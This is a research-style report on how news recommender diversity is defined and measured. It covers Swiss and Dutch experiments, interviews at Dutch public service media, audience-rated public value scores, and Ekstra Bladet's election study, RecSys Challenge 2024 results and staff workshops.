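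A defender of diversity by design can reply that a publisher is responsible for its own selection, whatever its readers see elsewhere. This argument suits a public broadcaster with a duty to offer certain content, but it is weaker support for a claim about effects, because a balanced list could still leave a reader's overall news diet lopsided. For example, a tenant who hears the landlords' case from every other source would still hear it more often than the tenants' case. A publisher can't track people across other media without invading their privacy, but it could ask a sample of volunteers what else they read, as Heitz and colleagues did.

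A survey about attitudes to diverse feeds, reported on snurb.info, points to a risk that people who already read widely benefit most from them, while others find them patronising. An experiment that recruits frequent news readers, as the Swiss one did, can't settle this because it leaves out the people of most concern.

An experiment can test whether a recommender is needed at all by including a group without one, as the Swiss experiment did with its chronological group. Both the narrow and the diverse group scored higher than the chronological group on the belief that journalism helps society, so that benefit, if it is real, didn't come from diversity.

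### What a null result can show

Suppose Carrow's daily raises its Representation score for half its readers, and after a month they are no more tolerant than the rest. The measure may be poor, the treatment may have been too weak, or the theory linking diversity to tolerance may be wrong. The editors need different evidence to test each explanation.

A measure is poor if the lists it scores highly lack the quality it is supposed to capture. Activation is a likely example, since it relies on a sentiment tool. The editors could check by asking a separate group of readers whether the high-scoring articles stirred them. If the articles did not, the experiment tested the sentiment tool and provides little evidence about the critical theory.

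Treatments can be weak because they are short, because readers skip the added articles, or because the comparison group already gets varied news. The Dutch experiment lasted one session, which its researchers give as a likely reason for the small effects, and the Swiss diverse feed was only slightly more diverse than the chronological one. Small samples also make effects harder to detect. With 28 people in one group and 88 in the other, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.6 standard deviations, which for tolerance is more than 0.4 points on the five-point scale. The Dutch study could detect differences of roughly 0.2 to 0.25 standard deviations, so its near-null result is much more informative, but only about the effects of a single session.

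An average near zero can also hide effects that cancel out. snurb.info lists this as a possible explanation for the Dutch result, along with a lower opinion of the articles' quality. With the Swiss coefficients, a gain for conservatives and a loss for liberals would nearly cancel out in a balanced group. Researchers can test for this if they decide in advance which groups to compare, because if they search for such groups afterwards, they will usually find one by chance.

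A finding of no change counts against the theory only if the articles had the intended quality, people read them for long enough, and the sample was large. Even then, it counts only against the prediction about readers. Liberal theory does not predict that a recommender will change anyone's attitudes. A deliberative theorist could also hold that tenants and landlords deserve equal space because they are equal citizens, whether or not either persuades anyone. A publisher that gives this reason for its target doesn't need to show that the target increases tolerance, but it also can't advertise that it does.

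A positive result is also ambiguous. The Swiss feed may have raised tolerance, but its scores were based on who read each article, so the result doesn't validate a measure that counts opinions in the text. To detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, a realistic size for changes in news, a newspaper would need about 1,570 readers in each of two groups to answer the survey. A newspaper with a large subscriber base could reach that number, but the Swiss study had far fewer people, at 151, as did the Lower Saxony study, at 143.

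## How Dutch public service media define diversity

In each of these experiments, researchers decided what counted as diverse. A media organisation that builds its own recommender has to decide for itself, and its staff may disagree. For *Diversity of What?*, Vrijenhoek, Daniil and colleagues (2024) interviewed twelve people at three Dutch public service media organisations, which exist to serve the public rather than make a profit. Six worked at a broadcaster, four at a library and two at a news organisation, all unnamed in the study. All three were building a recommender or considering one during the interviews, between December 2022 and March 2023.

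The three organisations were deliberately chosen to be fairly similar. They all select information and ideas for the public, so their staff could be expected to agree about diversity more than staff at a news site and a music service would.

### Choosing five items out of fifteen

Each interview included an exercise in which the participant acted as the recommender. The researchers prepared 15 items based on what the organisation offers, such as books or news articles, each with a title, a summary and a picture. The participant picked five that would make a diverse selection and explained the choices aloud while making them. The researchers were more interested in the reasons for including or rejecting an item than in the final five. They kept the instructions vague and did not describe a user, so if a participant asked who the list was for, this showed that the intended user mattered to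 their choices.

Two researchers then labelled the interviews with a shared set of codes, and compared their labels on one interview to check that they understood the codes the same way. They sorted the answers into goals (what the recommendations are for), aspects (what should vary) and tactics (how to make a list diverse).

### Three organisations, three goals

The news organisation wants to reach as many people as possible and keep them well informed. Its editors choose the front page by hand and can switch off the recommenders at any time. Nobody has built diversity into the software because the staff treat it as part of making the news, from choosing which events to cover to including several perspectives in a story. By this reasoning, any article a recommender picks is already diverse. But a recommender can still produce a list with little variety from a varied pool of articles. Using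 Ekstra Bladet's data, Kruse and colleagues found that two models can draw very different mixes from the same articles.

The broadcaster is an umbrella organisation for several smaller broadcasters, each representing a different section of Dutch society. It wants viewers to recognise themselves in its programmes and to get to know people unlike themselves and ideas unlike their own. Its staff agreed that viewers should always decide what they watch.

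The library holds every book published in or about the Netherlands and coordinates 138 public libraries. It wants to increase both the number of people who read and the amount they read. It also wants to correct long-standing biases in its collection, much of which is by white American men. Its staff disagreed about quality. Some were content for readers to borrow only comics and manga, while others wanted to steer them towards literature.

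### What people wanted to vary

The study's coding table lists 34 aspects. Eighteen describe the item, 14 describe people (the users, the creators and the people who appear in the content) and two describe the wider world. The table below lists some of these aspects and how many interviewees mentioned each.

| Aspect | Broadcaster (6 people) | Library (4) | News organisation (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
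| Topic | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Category or genre | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Viewpoint | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Place the item is about | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Popularity | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Creator | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Gender identity | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Current events | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Sentiment | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Some differences come from the kind of item being recommended. A news site has to drop old articles, while a library has good reason to recommend old books. People also disagreed about popularity. Some thought popular items were probably what users wanted, but an interviewee at the news organisation said it deliberately puts editors' choices ahead of sensational stories that would get more clicks.

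Some of the five democratic measures seem closer to practice than others. Ten of the twelve people mentioned viewpoint, which Representation needs, but only one mentioned sentiment, which Activation relies on.

Interviewees often used the terms culture, ethnicity, nationality and religion interchangeably, but they aren't interchangeable in a measure. For example, a Dutch citizen with Surinamese parents would be grouped with all other Dutch citizens in a count of nationalities, but not in a count of ethnic groups.

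### How people made a list diverse

Vrijenhoek and colleagues identified five tactics. Most people used several.

- **Vary the items in the list** (11 people). Most did this by category, much as intra-list distance does with topic labels. One person at the library instead chose five books on LGBTQ lives in different cultures and periods.
- **Choose items that are varied in themselves** (5 people). An example was a political programme with guests from most of the major parties.
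- **Match the user** (10 people). This could mean finding niche content, suiting a person's reading level or showing characters like them.
- **Depart from the user's habits** (6 people). The aim was to show people what else is available.
- **Compare the list with the world** (6 people). Some wanted to reflect it, for instance by showing political parties in proportion to their place in government. Others wanted to counter it by giving room to minorities and neglected subjects.

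Each tactic needs a different measure. Five talk shows, each with guests from every party, would score 0 on intra-list distance with topic labels, although a viewer of any one of them would hear the whole political range. The tactics also have to share the same five places. Five books from five genres could all be by white American men. An interviewee at the library said that combining several aspects was "really hard".

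People did not always want more variety, either. The news organisation would not lower its standards to get a wider range of quality, and someone at the library wanted books to fit the time a reader had. Vrijenhoek and colleagues conclude that a useful list often keeps one aspect fixed and varies another, for example by giving several viewpoints on a single topic.

### Recognising yourself and seeing further

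The broadcaster's two aims conflict, because helping viewers recognise themselves requires programmes close to their own lives, while broadening their horizons requires programmes further from them. Five of the twelve interviewees mentioned both tactics. In the 2026 thesis, Vrijenhoek connects the two aims with Calibration, which compares a list with a reader's history. Recognition calls for a close match and broadening for a loose one, so a score that is good for one aim can be bad for the other.

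One interviewee at the broadcaster said colleagues also confused two meanings of diversity. Some thought of it as different people getting different recommendations, and others as looking at one topic from several perspectives. In practice, the interviewee said, "those two things kind of mix". On Fragmentation, which measures how far readers see different stories, the first meaning calls for a high score and the second for a low one, because readers have to share a topic to see the same topic from several perspectives.

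Whether an item broadens someone's view also depends on the person. A documentary about a mosque in Rotterdam might show one viewer a life like her own and show her neighbour something new. Several interviewees treated LGBTQ-themed items as diverse in themselves, which makes sense only if they were imagining a viewer from the majority.

One list can sometimes serve both aims if each applies to a different aspect of the articles. Jonas, who reads almost only football news, might recognise his interests in an interview with a goalkeeper who came to the country as a refugee, and learn about asylum from it. A calibration score by topic would treat the interview as just another football article, so a publisher with both aims would need one measure for topics and another for the people in the articles.

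But to show readers characters of their own ethnicity, religion or sexuality, the software would have to know or guess these things about them, a problem that matching by topic mostly avoids. Drawing on work by Naudts and others, Vrijenhoek proposes giving communities a choice between algorithms and a say in their design, and suggests that this may be better than a technical solution.

### What twelve interviews can show

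The researchers chose the 15 items, so they influenced which aspects came up. A set without politics would probably have led to fewer remarks about politics. The broadcaster's list combined fixed items with those popular on the day, so its interviews aren't fully comparable with one another. The news organisation's staff judged news that was already a few months old.

Eleven of the interviewees were white and nine were men. Vrijenhoek and colleagues say this reflects the Dutch workforce in this field, but people tend to be less aware of the needs of groups they don't belong to. The study therefore describes how these employees think about diversity but cannot show how they should define it. It also interviewed few people per organisation. Neither interviewee at the news organisation mentioned gender identity, but a third interviewee might have.

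The interviewees worked in business, curation, product management and technology. To protect their anonymity, the study identifies each person only by organisation, so readers can't check whether developers and editors gave different answers, which a publisher with a mixed team would want to know. The researchers also do not rank the aspects, because how often people mention something does not show how much it matters.

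### A public value score from viewers

The broadcaster already used one measure. Its daily survey asks users about programmes they recently watched, for instance whether certain population groups or several perspectives were present. It combines the answers into a public value score for each programme, and its recommender balances this score with the viewer's past behaviour. *Civic Ground Truth in News Recommenders* (Meese and Herbertson, 2025) describes such a system at NPO, the umbrella organisation of Dutch public broadcasting, which polls thousands of people a day through a mobile app.

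The effect depends on the weight of the score. Suppose a quiz show scores 0.9 for personal relevance and 0.3 for public value, and a documentary about debt scores 0.6 and 0.8. If public value counts for 20%, the quiz show ranks higher, with 0.78 to the documentary's 0.64. If it counts for half, the documentary ranks higher, with 0.70 to 0.60. The order changes at 37.5%, so whoever sets the weight decides how much the survey affects the ranking.

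The score's advantage is that people who watched the programme judge its content, which software does poorly. But it describes single programmes, so a list of five excellent documentaries about debt would have a high average score and very little variety. An average can also hide the opinion of the group portrayed. If 90 viewers from the majority give a programme 4 out of 5 for its portrayal of a minority and ten viewers from that minority give it 1, the average is 3.7. A broadcaster could avoid this by reporting the groups separately, if enough people answer and are willing to state their background.

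According to its annual review, *Terugblik 2025*, NPO must also report each year what the public thinks of how its channels reflect women, people with a bicultural background and people with disabilities.

### Asking a whole country to rate the news

A survey of viewers leaves out everyone who chose not to watch. Meese and Herbertson, who work at RMIT University in Melbourne, propose asking a nationally representative sample of Australians instead. They call the result "civic ground truth", which they define as the audience's judgements about the societal importance of news. The plan has five steps:

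1. Collect every article that News.com.au, a popular commercial site, publishes in a month.
2. Let software describe each headline by its prominence (how often people look up the named people or places on Wikipedia), its emotional tone and how surprising its wording is.
3. Group similar articles and draw a sample from every group.
4. Ask each respondent to rate some of these articles for personal interest, public interest and narrower kinds of public value, after reading a short description of the public interest.
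5. Train a model on the ratings to predict scores for other articles, which a recommender can then use to reorder its list.

The survey also asks about respondents' relationship to news and civic life, so the model could produce different scores for different kinds of citizen. Meese and Herbertson hope this will stop majority opinion from overriding minority views.

The plan gives citizens a say in what counts as valuable news. Participatory theorists would want this, but most work on these measures does not include it. However, citizens would start from the researchers' description of the public interest and their choice of narrower categories, which draw on Australian legislation and earlier research, including RADio.

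The method was untested when Meese and Herbertson published it. The questionnaire and the set of articles were nearly ready, but they had not yet run the survey, and they call much of the proposal "anticipatory". They expect some respondents to find a story important but dull, and they have not decided what a recommender should show these people.

The fifth step looks like the weakest. "Council votes on rent cap" and "Council votes on new logo" name the same body in the same neutral tone, so a model that relies on prominence, tone and surprise would probably give them similar scores, while people would rate them very differently. The researchers could test this by hiding some of the rated articles from the model and comparing its predictions with the real ratings. Minorities are also hard to represent with a sample, because a group with 3% of the population would supply about 30 of every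 1,000 respondents, each of whom would rate only a few articles.

### Why a standard definition may be out of reach

Vrijenhoek and colleagues conclude that a standard definition of diversity is unlikely even among public service media. They recommend that each organisation define the term for its own system and explain the definition clearly.

They base this partly on the idea of an essentially contested concept, which the philosopher W. B. Gallie introduced in the 1950s. People keep disagreeing about such a concept even after hearing all the arguments, because they disagree about what is valuable. Democracy was one of Gallie's examples. A glossary could clear up a simple ambiguity, such as the two uses of "source diversity", but it couldn't settle whether political parties should get proportional or equal room, because people on both sides already understand each other.

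Kari Karppinen, a media policy scholar, has applied the idea to media pluralism. On this view, a standard measure can make a choice of values look like a technical fact. Researchers may also settle on whatever is easiest to count.

The interviews only partly support this conclusion. A wide range of answers to a deliberately vague task does not show that the twelve interviewees would still disagree after discussing it, and the researchers did not bring them together to find out. The interviewees also agreed on much of what matters, since everyone mentioned topic and ten mentioned viewpoint. The conflict between recognition and broadening is better evidence, because discussion would not make the two aims the same.

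### The case for standards

Without a standard, broadcasters can't compare their scores, and researchers can't show that a new algorithm is better than an old one. Vrijenhoek and colleagues accept this, but note that even standard accuracy metrics often differ between implementations.

Shared definitions also let newsrooms share code, which matters most to small ones that can't afford to write their own. The RADio software is public, and the Informfully team has built it into a ready-made framework. In the thesis, Vrijenhoek warns that developers may run such code without understanding it, and argues that no off-the-shelf algorithm can "optimise for diversity" in every organisation.

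The strongest argument against letting an organisation write its own definition of diversity is accountability, because it can pick a flattering one. In May 2026 the independent Evaluatiecommissie NPO reported on the whole of Dutch public broadcasting in *Focus op de kernwaarden*. The law lists pluriformity, roughly the representation of society's different groups and views, among public broadcasting's core values. The committee found that even extensive annual reports left it unclear how pluriform the programmes were, and asked for clear definitions and operational goals.

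VRT, the public broadcaster of Dutch-speaking Flanders in Belgium, has a contract with the government requiring a recommender that broadens people's tastes (Iordache, Martin and Johnson, 2025, *Public service algorithms*). VRT therefore created a "taste score", which rises as a person's viewing spreads over a fixed set of categories, mostly genres. The media regulator could then check progress, and reported that the score doubled between September and December 2022 among users who had started with a low one.

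The result is less impressive than it sounds, because people selected for an unusually low score tend to score higher later even if nothing changes, and the regulator noted that editors' choices also contributed. VRT said that the score varied over the year. The measure is also narrow, since someone who watches drama, sport and quizzes counts as having broad tastes by genre even if they watch no news. One VRT employee told Iordache and colleagues that the obligation made it much harder to build an algorithm that performed well. Still, outsiders could examine and criticise the score, which they can't do with a general promise to be diverse.

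People can agree on a measure without agreeing on a concept. Governments publish poverty rates based on a fixed income line, which are useful for comparing years and countries even though people dispute what poverty is. Public broadcasters could similarly publish a shared measure of topic spread, the one aspect that all twelve interviewees mentioned, alongside their own measures. Topics would be the easiest standard to agree on, but they reveal little about viewpoints or minorities, and organisations might neglect whatever the standard left out. RADio's common formula is a compromise in which organisations share a scale but each chooses which aspect to measure and what target to set.

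Vrijenhoek and colleagues expect an organisation to need a good deal of internal discussion before it can build a local definition of diversity into software. To make such discussions concrete, Harbers, Hajri and Stembert (2024), in *Responsible AI in practice*, turned a framework for diversity in news recommenders into four prototypes, each with a different balance between personalisation and diversity. They presented these to stakeholders at a prominent Dutch public media organisation. In workshops at Ekstra Bladet, editors, developers and business staff designed the measures themselves.

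## Three attempts to measure recommendations at Ekstra Bladet

Before those workshops began, researchers had evaluated Ekstra Bladet's recommenders in two other ways. Communication scholars compared readers who did and did not receive personalised news during an election, and computer scientists ran an international competition using the newspaper's data.

Ekstra Bladet has close to a million daily users. Its owner, JP/Politikens Media Group, also publishes Politiken and Jyllands-Posten, which emphasize entertainment less. According to survey figures that Vrijenhoek cites, Ekstra Bladet reaches almost 30% of Danes online each week, but only 36% trust it, compared with 85% for the public broadcaster DR.

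### Eighty per cent more clicks

The newspaper began experimenting with AI in late 2019 and later set up Platform Intelligence in News, a project with three Danish universities. Kruse and three colleagues described an early trial in a 2023 conference paper, *Creating the next generation of news experience on ekstrabladet.dk with recommender systems*. Personalisation raised the click-through rate, the share of displayed articles that readers click, by 80%, equivalent to a rise from five articles in every 100 to nine. But, as in the tests on the public dataset, two recommenders with comparable accuracy changed the mix of sections in quite different ways.

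*How Denmark’s Ekstra Bladet used AI to boost subscriptions by 35%* (Gupta, 2025) describes the larger system that followed, which gave the homepage six rows of articles that readers can swipe through. Collaborative filtering fills the top rows, content-based models the middle ones, and hybrids of the two the bottom ones. Kasper Lindskow, the group's head of AI, told Gupta that the team chose this mix after more than 50 tests on live readers. Collaborative filtering had favoured stories that were already popular, while the content-based models rarely surprised readers with stories outside their usual reading.

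According to the published business results, reading of free articles rose 110%, reading of paid articles rose 38% and subscription sales rose 35%. Gupta doesn't describe a control group for these figures, so some of the growth may have had other causes. Combining several models limits the damage any one of them can do, but the newspaper can combine them without deciding what mix of news it wants. A rise in subscriptions doesn't show whether the mix is right.

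### Personalised readers during the 2022 election

Einarsson, Helles and Lomborg (2024), in *Algorithmic agenda-setting*, tested a working recommender on Ekstra Bladet's site during the 2022 Danish general election. They started from agenda-setting theory, which holds that news media influence which issues people consider important by how prominently they cover them. Editors who choose one front page set the same agenda for everybody, and the researchers wanted to know whether personalisation changed it.

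A group of 63,721 readers got personalised recommendations, while a control group of 16,051 saw only the editors' selection. The team compared the balance between hard news, such as politics and business, and soft news, such as celebrities and lifestyle. It also compared which politicians and issues appeared, and how the articles portrayed the politicians.

Readers who got personalised news saw softer stories, a narrower range of topics, politicians and issues, and somewhat more about right-wing parties. Einarsson and colleagues call the effects "significant but small". With groups this large, even tiny differences can be statistically significant. A simple comparison between the groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.025 standard deviations. In the Swiss experiment on tolerance, the difference had to be about 0.6 standard deviations for the same chance of detection.

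A small effect can still matter if it is always in the same direction. One additional article per reader about a particular party during a campaign would mean little to each reader, but it would add up to nearly 64,000 views across the personalised group. Einarsson and colleagues add that such effects are unanticipated and hard to discover, so they argue for monitoring recommenders continuously.

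Some of the effect was indirect, because personalisation changed what people read, which in turn changed what they saw. For instance, someone who clicks on a recommended celebrity story will find different links on its page from those on the front page. A publisher therefore can't predict the effect on readers just by inspecting the software's list of recommendations.

Holzleitner and colleagues found a more even spread across sections at Aftenposten, but personalisation there replaced an automatic ranking, not an editors' selection. It is harder for software to match an editor who deliberately puts politics on the front page during an election campaign.

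The election study also uses the editors' selection as its standard without testing whether that selection was any good. If the front page had neglected a party, a recommender that neglected it equally would have shown no effect.

### A competition decided on clicks

The ACM Conference on Recommender Systems (RecSys) holds a competition every year with data from a different organisation, and Ekstra Bladet hosted it in 2024. The task, as usual, was to predict clicks in a log of past visits, and the team with the highest AUC won. *RecSys Challenge 2024* (Kruse, Lindskow and colleagues, 2024) reports that 145 teams made 774 submissions.

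The organisers also wanted to know what news the entries would recommend, so they ran an additional test that did not count towards the result. They used the same 200,000 invented visits and 250 new articles as the comparison of two models in *EB-NeRD*, and examined the top five articles each entry picked. The table shows the five best entries and two simple rankings for comparison. The last four columns show the percentage of recommendations from four of the newspaper's eight categories.

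| Entry | AUC | Intra-list distance | Share of the 250 articles recommended to anyone (%) | News | Sport | Entertainment | Auto-generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| :D (winner) | 89.24 | 0.77 | 63.2 | 41.6 | 15.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| BlackPearl | 88.15 | 0.69 | 32.0 | 4.2 | 1.9 | 36.4 | 5.0 |
| Tom3TK | 87.07 | 0.71 | 61.2 | 10.6 | 25.3 | 22.3 | 0.5 |
| axi2017 | 86.92 | 0.62 | 40.0 | 2.5 | 32.4 | 12.8 | 34.8 |
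| hrec | 86.67 | 0.76 | 21.6 | 28.3 | 5.9 | 0.3 | 50.1 |
| Most clicked | 59.70 | 0.84 | 2.0 | 20.0 | 40.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Random | 49.98 | 0.75 | 100.0 | 16.0 | 16.8 | 8.4 | 38.0 |

The winner and the runner-up were about one point apart on accuracy, but news made up 42% of the winner's recommendations and only 4% of the runner-up's. News made up 16% of the random ranking, which drew evenly on all 250 articles and so reflects the pool. The winner therefore recommended news at 2.6 times its share of the pool, and the runner-up at about a quarter of its share. Half of the fifth-placed team's recommendations were auto-generated articles, which are short reports that Ekstra Bladet's software writes on subjects such as train delays, the weather and house sales. Few editors would want to fill half a page with them.

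The newspaper could not have detected any of this from intra-list distance. The ranking that scored highest on it showed all 200,000 readers the same five most-clicked articles, two of which were about sport. Those five articles were varied, but the other 245 of the 250 reached nobody. In this test, the category percentages were easier to interpret than the standard diversity score, and an editor could have disputed them.

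The accuracy scores had a problem too. It emerged during the competition that some of the data contained information a live website wouldn't have, such as how popular an article would become. The organisers allowed teams to use this information because a ban would have been hard to enforce, but asked them to report their results with and without it. Without it, the winning team's score fell from 88.64 to 76.99, and the runner-up's fell from 88.15 to 82.20. The teams ran this check in different ways, so the scores don't prove that the wrong team won, but they suggest that a lead of one point meant little.

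Kruse and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed log can't show what readers see over months or how far audiences drift apart. They write that publishers will have to set goals that match their editorial values before recommenders can optimise for those goals.

### Diversity invited but not scored

The organisers promised on the competition's website to "embrace the normative complexities" of news recommendation. Heitz, Inel and Vrijenhoek took this seriously and entered a system that could favour diversity. In *Recommendations for the Recommenders* (2024), they concluded that the rules gave entrants no reason to favour diversity, because only AUC determined the ranking.

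Heitz and colleagues also objected that the organisers never explained what diversity meant for Ekstra Bladet. The website displayed an intra-list distance, which may not match what editors or readers mean by diversity. They suggested using the election study instead, so that teams would try to predict clicks while keeping the balance of soft news and political actors close to the newspaper's usual balance.

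The task left little room for variety because the software could only reorder the articles that came with each visit, about eleven on average. Nobody outside the newspaper knew how those articles had been chosen or where they had appeared on the screen. A reader may have clicked an article simply because it was at the top.

Their own entry fit the task badly. It starts from a reader and moves to the articles that person has clicked, then to other people who clicked them, and then to what else those people clicked. It lowers the scores of popular articles. If no path reaches a candidate article, the system ranks by date, newest first. The entry's AUC was 50.05, about the same as chance.

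Heitz and colleagues present their results as evidence of a trade-off between accuracy and diversity, but stress that other research has combined the two. The organisers' final table supports the trade-off less clearly. Heitz and colleagues' entry scored almost the same as the random ranking on intra-list distance, novelty and difference from past reading, so it isn't a fair example of how much accuracy a diverse recommender would lose. The winner also had a slightly higher intra-list distance than the random ranking.

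The argument about incentives is stronger. Heitz and colleagues grant that a single clear score makes it easier to name a winner, but they propose several leaderboards and explicit definitions. They also propose testing the best entries on live readers, as the 2017 competition did. They address these proposals mostly to the conference, because young researchers learn from its competitions which problems count as important.

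### Four sessions with mixed staff

Vrijenhoek, one of these critics, then worked with colleagues and Ekstra Bladet staff to define measures that would suit the newspaper. They held four two-hour sessions, the first three two weeks apart and the last a few months later, once the researchers had turned the group's ideas into code.

| Session | Task | Editorial | Technical | Business | Strategy | Total |
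|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Learn about one another's work | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| 2 | Decide what the recommenders are for | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| 3 | Design measures | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 4 | Judge the working measures | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 8 |

The organisers gave priority to the availability of editorial and technical staff, and required business and strategy staff only for the first session. Even so, only one editorial staff member attended the session where the group set its goals, along with four technical staff. The group voted in that session on which goals mattered most, and the newsroom had one of the seven votes.

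**Learning about one another's work.** Participants said the newspaper's mission was to inform and entertain, to challenge authority and to "give a voice to the little guy". They hoped recommenders would help readers find stories they had missed, since even the most frequent readers can't keep up with everything the newspaper publishes. They feared that software trained on past clicks would push soft news and produce a page that no longer felt like Ekstra Bladet. One participant accepted that the newspaper favours some content, as long as the newsroom is the one "who decides what way we're biased".

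**Deciding what the recommenders are for.** For each goal, the group had to state what the recommender does and why, where it appears, who uses it and when. This led them to describe several recommenders instead of one. One would fill a row on the front page with a good mix of the day's important topics. Another would show occasional visitors the big stories that had dropped off the front page. A "next click" recommender below each article would only try to keep people reading. Others would show local news, crime or the "page 9 girl", a glamour photograph of a woman in lingerie, only to people who wanted them.

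This was probably the most useful step in the series, because a single diversity score for the site would have combined the front page, where the group wanted variety, with the links below an article, where it mainly wanted clicks.

**Designing measures.** The researchers introduced the usual accuracy scores and RADio's divergence scores. The participants then specified what each measure should capture, where on the site it applied and what value they hoped to see. One insisted that no single view of the page should contain only sport, although a reader could see a lot of sport in total. Others worried that readers who got only relationship stories might click more in the short term but would stop thinking of Ekstra Bladet as a newspaper with a broad mix.

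### Seven measures in code

The group designed four measures: topic distribution, surprise, niche interests and newsworthiness. The researchers added the other measures based on the discussion. They used only information already in EB-NeRD, the newspaper's public dataset, so they had to use proxies for several ideas.

| Measure | What participants wanted | How the researchers computed it | Desired result |
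|---|---|---|---|
| Topic distribution | Every set of recommendations has a mix typical of Ekstra Bladet | Divergence between the sections in the list, with more weight on top positions, and the sections of all published articles | Low |
| Surprise | Subjects that are new to the reader but still appealing | Divergence between the topics in the list and those in the reader's history, both weighted by order | High |
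| Niche interests | Stories for small audiences find those audiences | Share of articles that are among the least-viewed quarter | High |
| Newsworthiness | Important news comes first | Share of hard news, with more weight on top positions | High at the top of the page |
| Premium | The newspaper's own and more profitable journalism | Share of articles behind the paywall | Some, but not too much |
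| Age | No out-of-date stories | Average number of days between publication and recommendation | Low |
| Page 9 | Glamour photographs don't put off other readers | Whether the list contains one and whether the reader has opened one before | Only for readers who have |

Some of the stand-in measures are close to the original ideas, and the page 9 measure is nearly exact. For surprise, a participant had asked for a poor fit with the reader's history and some sign that the reader would like the story anyway, but the code checks only the poor fit. Ten random articles on gardening and tax law would get an excellent surprise score for Jonas, who reads almost nothing but football.

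Participants wanted to promote articles by their own reporters over those bought from a news agency, which one participant called boring. The dataset doesn't record who produced an article, so for the premium measure the researchers counted articles behind the paywall instead. This leaves out free articles by Ekstra Bladet reporters, even scoops.

Average age is also easily distorted by old articles. The fixed dataset contains articles from many years ago, and the test algorithms often recommended them. One ten-year-old article in a list of ten raises the average by 365 days, even if the other nine appeared that morning. The participants worried more about recent articles that quickly become obsolete. During a big event, the newspaper may publish 20 short updates in a few hours, and most of them are obsolete a day later. The group thought it better to keep such articles out of the candidate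 pool than to measure them afterwards.

Vrijenhoek and the workshop team knew that many of these versions were too simple. They argue that the simplifications fairly reflect how measures get built in practice, and they used them to prompt better definitions.

### Why participants rejected their own definition

In the third session, the group described newsworthiness as the balance of hard and soft news. One participant wanted no soft news at the top of the page, "even if the dog is really cute". The researchers followed this description and classed business, politics and war as hard news, and celebrities, lifestyle and entertainment as soft news, much as the election study had done.

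When participants saw the result in the fourth session, they began asking how the code treated particular cases, such as whether weather or crime counted as hard news. They then decided that the division was a poor measure of newsworthiness. They now thought a newsworthy article was one about a subject that matters at that moment.

Their example was drones, which had long been a niche subject. After people saw drones over Copenhagen, any news about them became breaking news. A fixed list of hard and soft sections gives a drone story the same label before and after the sightings. The measure of niche interests failed for a similar reason, since a story with few readers isn't necessarily about a niche subject. One participant said, "maybe the article wasn't clicked a lot because it was just bad".

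A page with a high share of hard news may therefore still miss what matters today. This doesn't undermine the election study's finding that readers given personalised recommendations saw softer news, because that study set out to measure the type of news.

A better measure would need an up-to-date list of important topics. When the researchers asked who would maintain it, a participant replied that "in Ekstra Bladet, nobody will do that". The group suggested using AI instead. Vrijenhoek points out a tension between this suggestion and the group's wish to know exactly how each measure worked, because a model that decides what is important would be harder to inspect than a list.

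Manual work may be less of an obstacle than the group assumed. Aftenposten's journalists already enter a news value for each article when they publish it. Ekstra Bladet's editors make similar judgements all day when they decide which stories go on the front page and how long they stay there. If the newspaper stored those decisions, the time an article spent near the top could serve as a rough score that everyone would understand, with no extra work. The score would repeat the editors' blind spots, but the group wanted recommenders to follow editorial judgement.

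### Equal time for parties

The workshops produced no measure of political balance. One participant said it wasn't the newspaper's job to act like a public service and give "an equal amount of time for each party". Vrijenhoek connects this with Ekstra Bladet's view of itself as a watchdog that opposes authority. A newspaper that wants to hold the powerful to account will write more about them, and more still about whoever is involved in a scandal at the time.

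That is a good reason to reject equal shares as a target, but not to stop counting parties. The election study compared what personalised readers saw with the editors' selection, not with an equal split between parties, and found that the software had shifted the balance somewhat to the right. The participant who accepted bias as long as the newsroom chose it was talking about kinds of content, but the same principle would make this shift a problem. Ekstra Bladet could measure the shift by using its own front page as the target, without promising any party a set amount of attention.

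### Charts that people could read but not use

In the final session, two groups of participants interpreted charts of each measure, then chose an algorithm for each goal they had set earlier. The charts compared the neural recommenders LSTUR and NRMS with the diversity-oriented D-RDW and a random selection. They showed how scores varied among readers, which is more informative than an average but harder to interpret.

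Most participants read the charts correctly and made sensible choices, but they felt unsure of themselves. One said, "I think I'm not clever enough to interpret this," and a colleague felt the same. Technical staff were uncomfortable with the charts too, so the problem wasn't only that editors seldom work with graphs.

None of the participants could connect a score with anything they knew. One said they would need to follow the measures for a long time alongside something familiar, such as the site's normal traffic statistics. This was impossible with the prototypes because they applied research algorithms to a log from 2023, while the editors knew the page that their own recommenders were filling that day. Participants also thought it would help to see results for particular groups of readers, such as which topics women of a certain age mostly saw.

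The other difficulty was knowing how to respond to a poor score. Imagining one, a participant asked, "But what could I do then?" Editors can move a story up the front page, but a chart of divergences didn't show them what to change. They wanted to try a change on a small group of readers and see its effect before applying it to everyone. The newspaper had already run more than 50 tests of that kind, so another department had part of what the editors needed.

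Vrijenhoek concludes that divergence charts may be something to work towards, but may not suit a first conversation between editors and developers. She suggests that one person in the organisation should understand the whole system and act as a bridge between teams.

### Why the three attempts measured different things

| | Election study | RecSys Challenge | Workshops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the measures | Communication scholars | Data scientists at the newspaper and universities | The newspaper's staff, with researchers |
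| What a good recommendation resembles | The editors' selection | The reader's clicks | Ekstra Bladet's usual mix, depending on the place on the page |
| Evidence | About 80,000 readers during an election | A log of six weeks in 2023 | The same log, with algorithms from research |
| Political parties | Counted | Not counted | Participants declined |

Vrijenhoek suggests that a lack of contact explains some of the differences. Several participants said the workshops were the first time they had spoken to colleagues from the other department, and more meetings might bring views closer together. But lack of contact can't be the whole explanation, because Lindskow helped organise the competition and Vrijenhoek thanks him for making the workshops possible, yet the two projects still had little in common.

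The attempts also served different purposes. A competition with 145 teams needs an indisputable score that a computer can calculate from stored data, and clicks provide one. Scholars who study how media affect democracy need to compare groups of readers, and can spend many months analysing the results. Newsroom staff want to know whether tomorrow's page will look like their newspaper. More conversation would help each group understand the others' measures, but the groups would still have different questions to answer.

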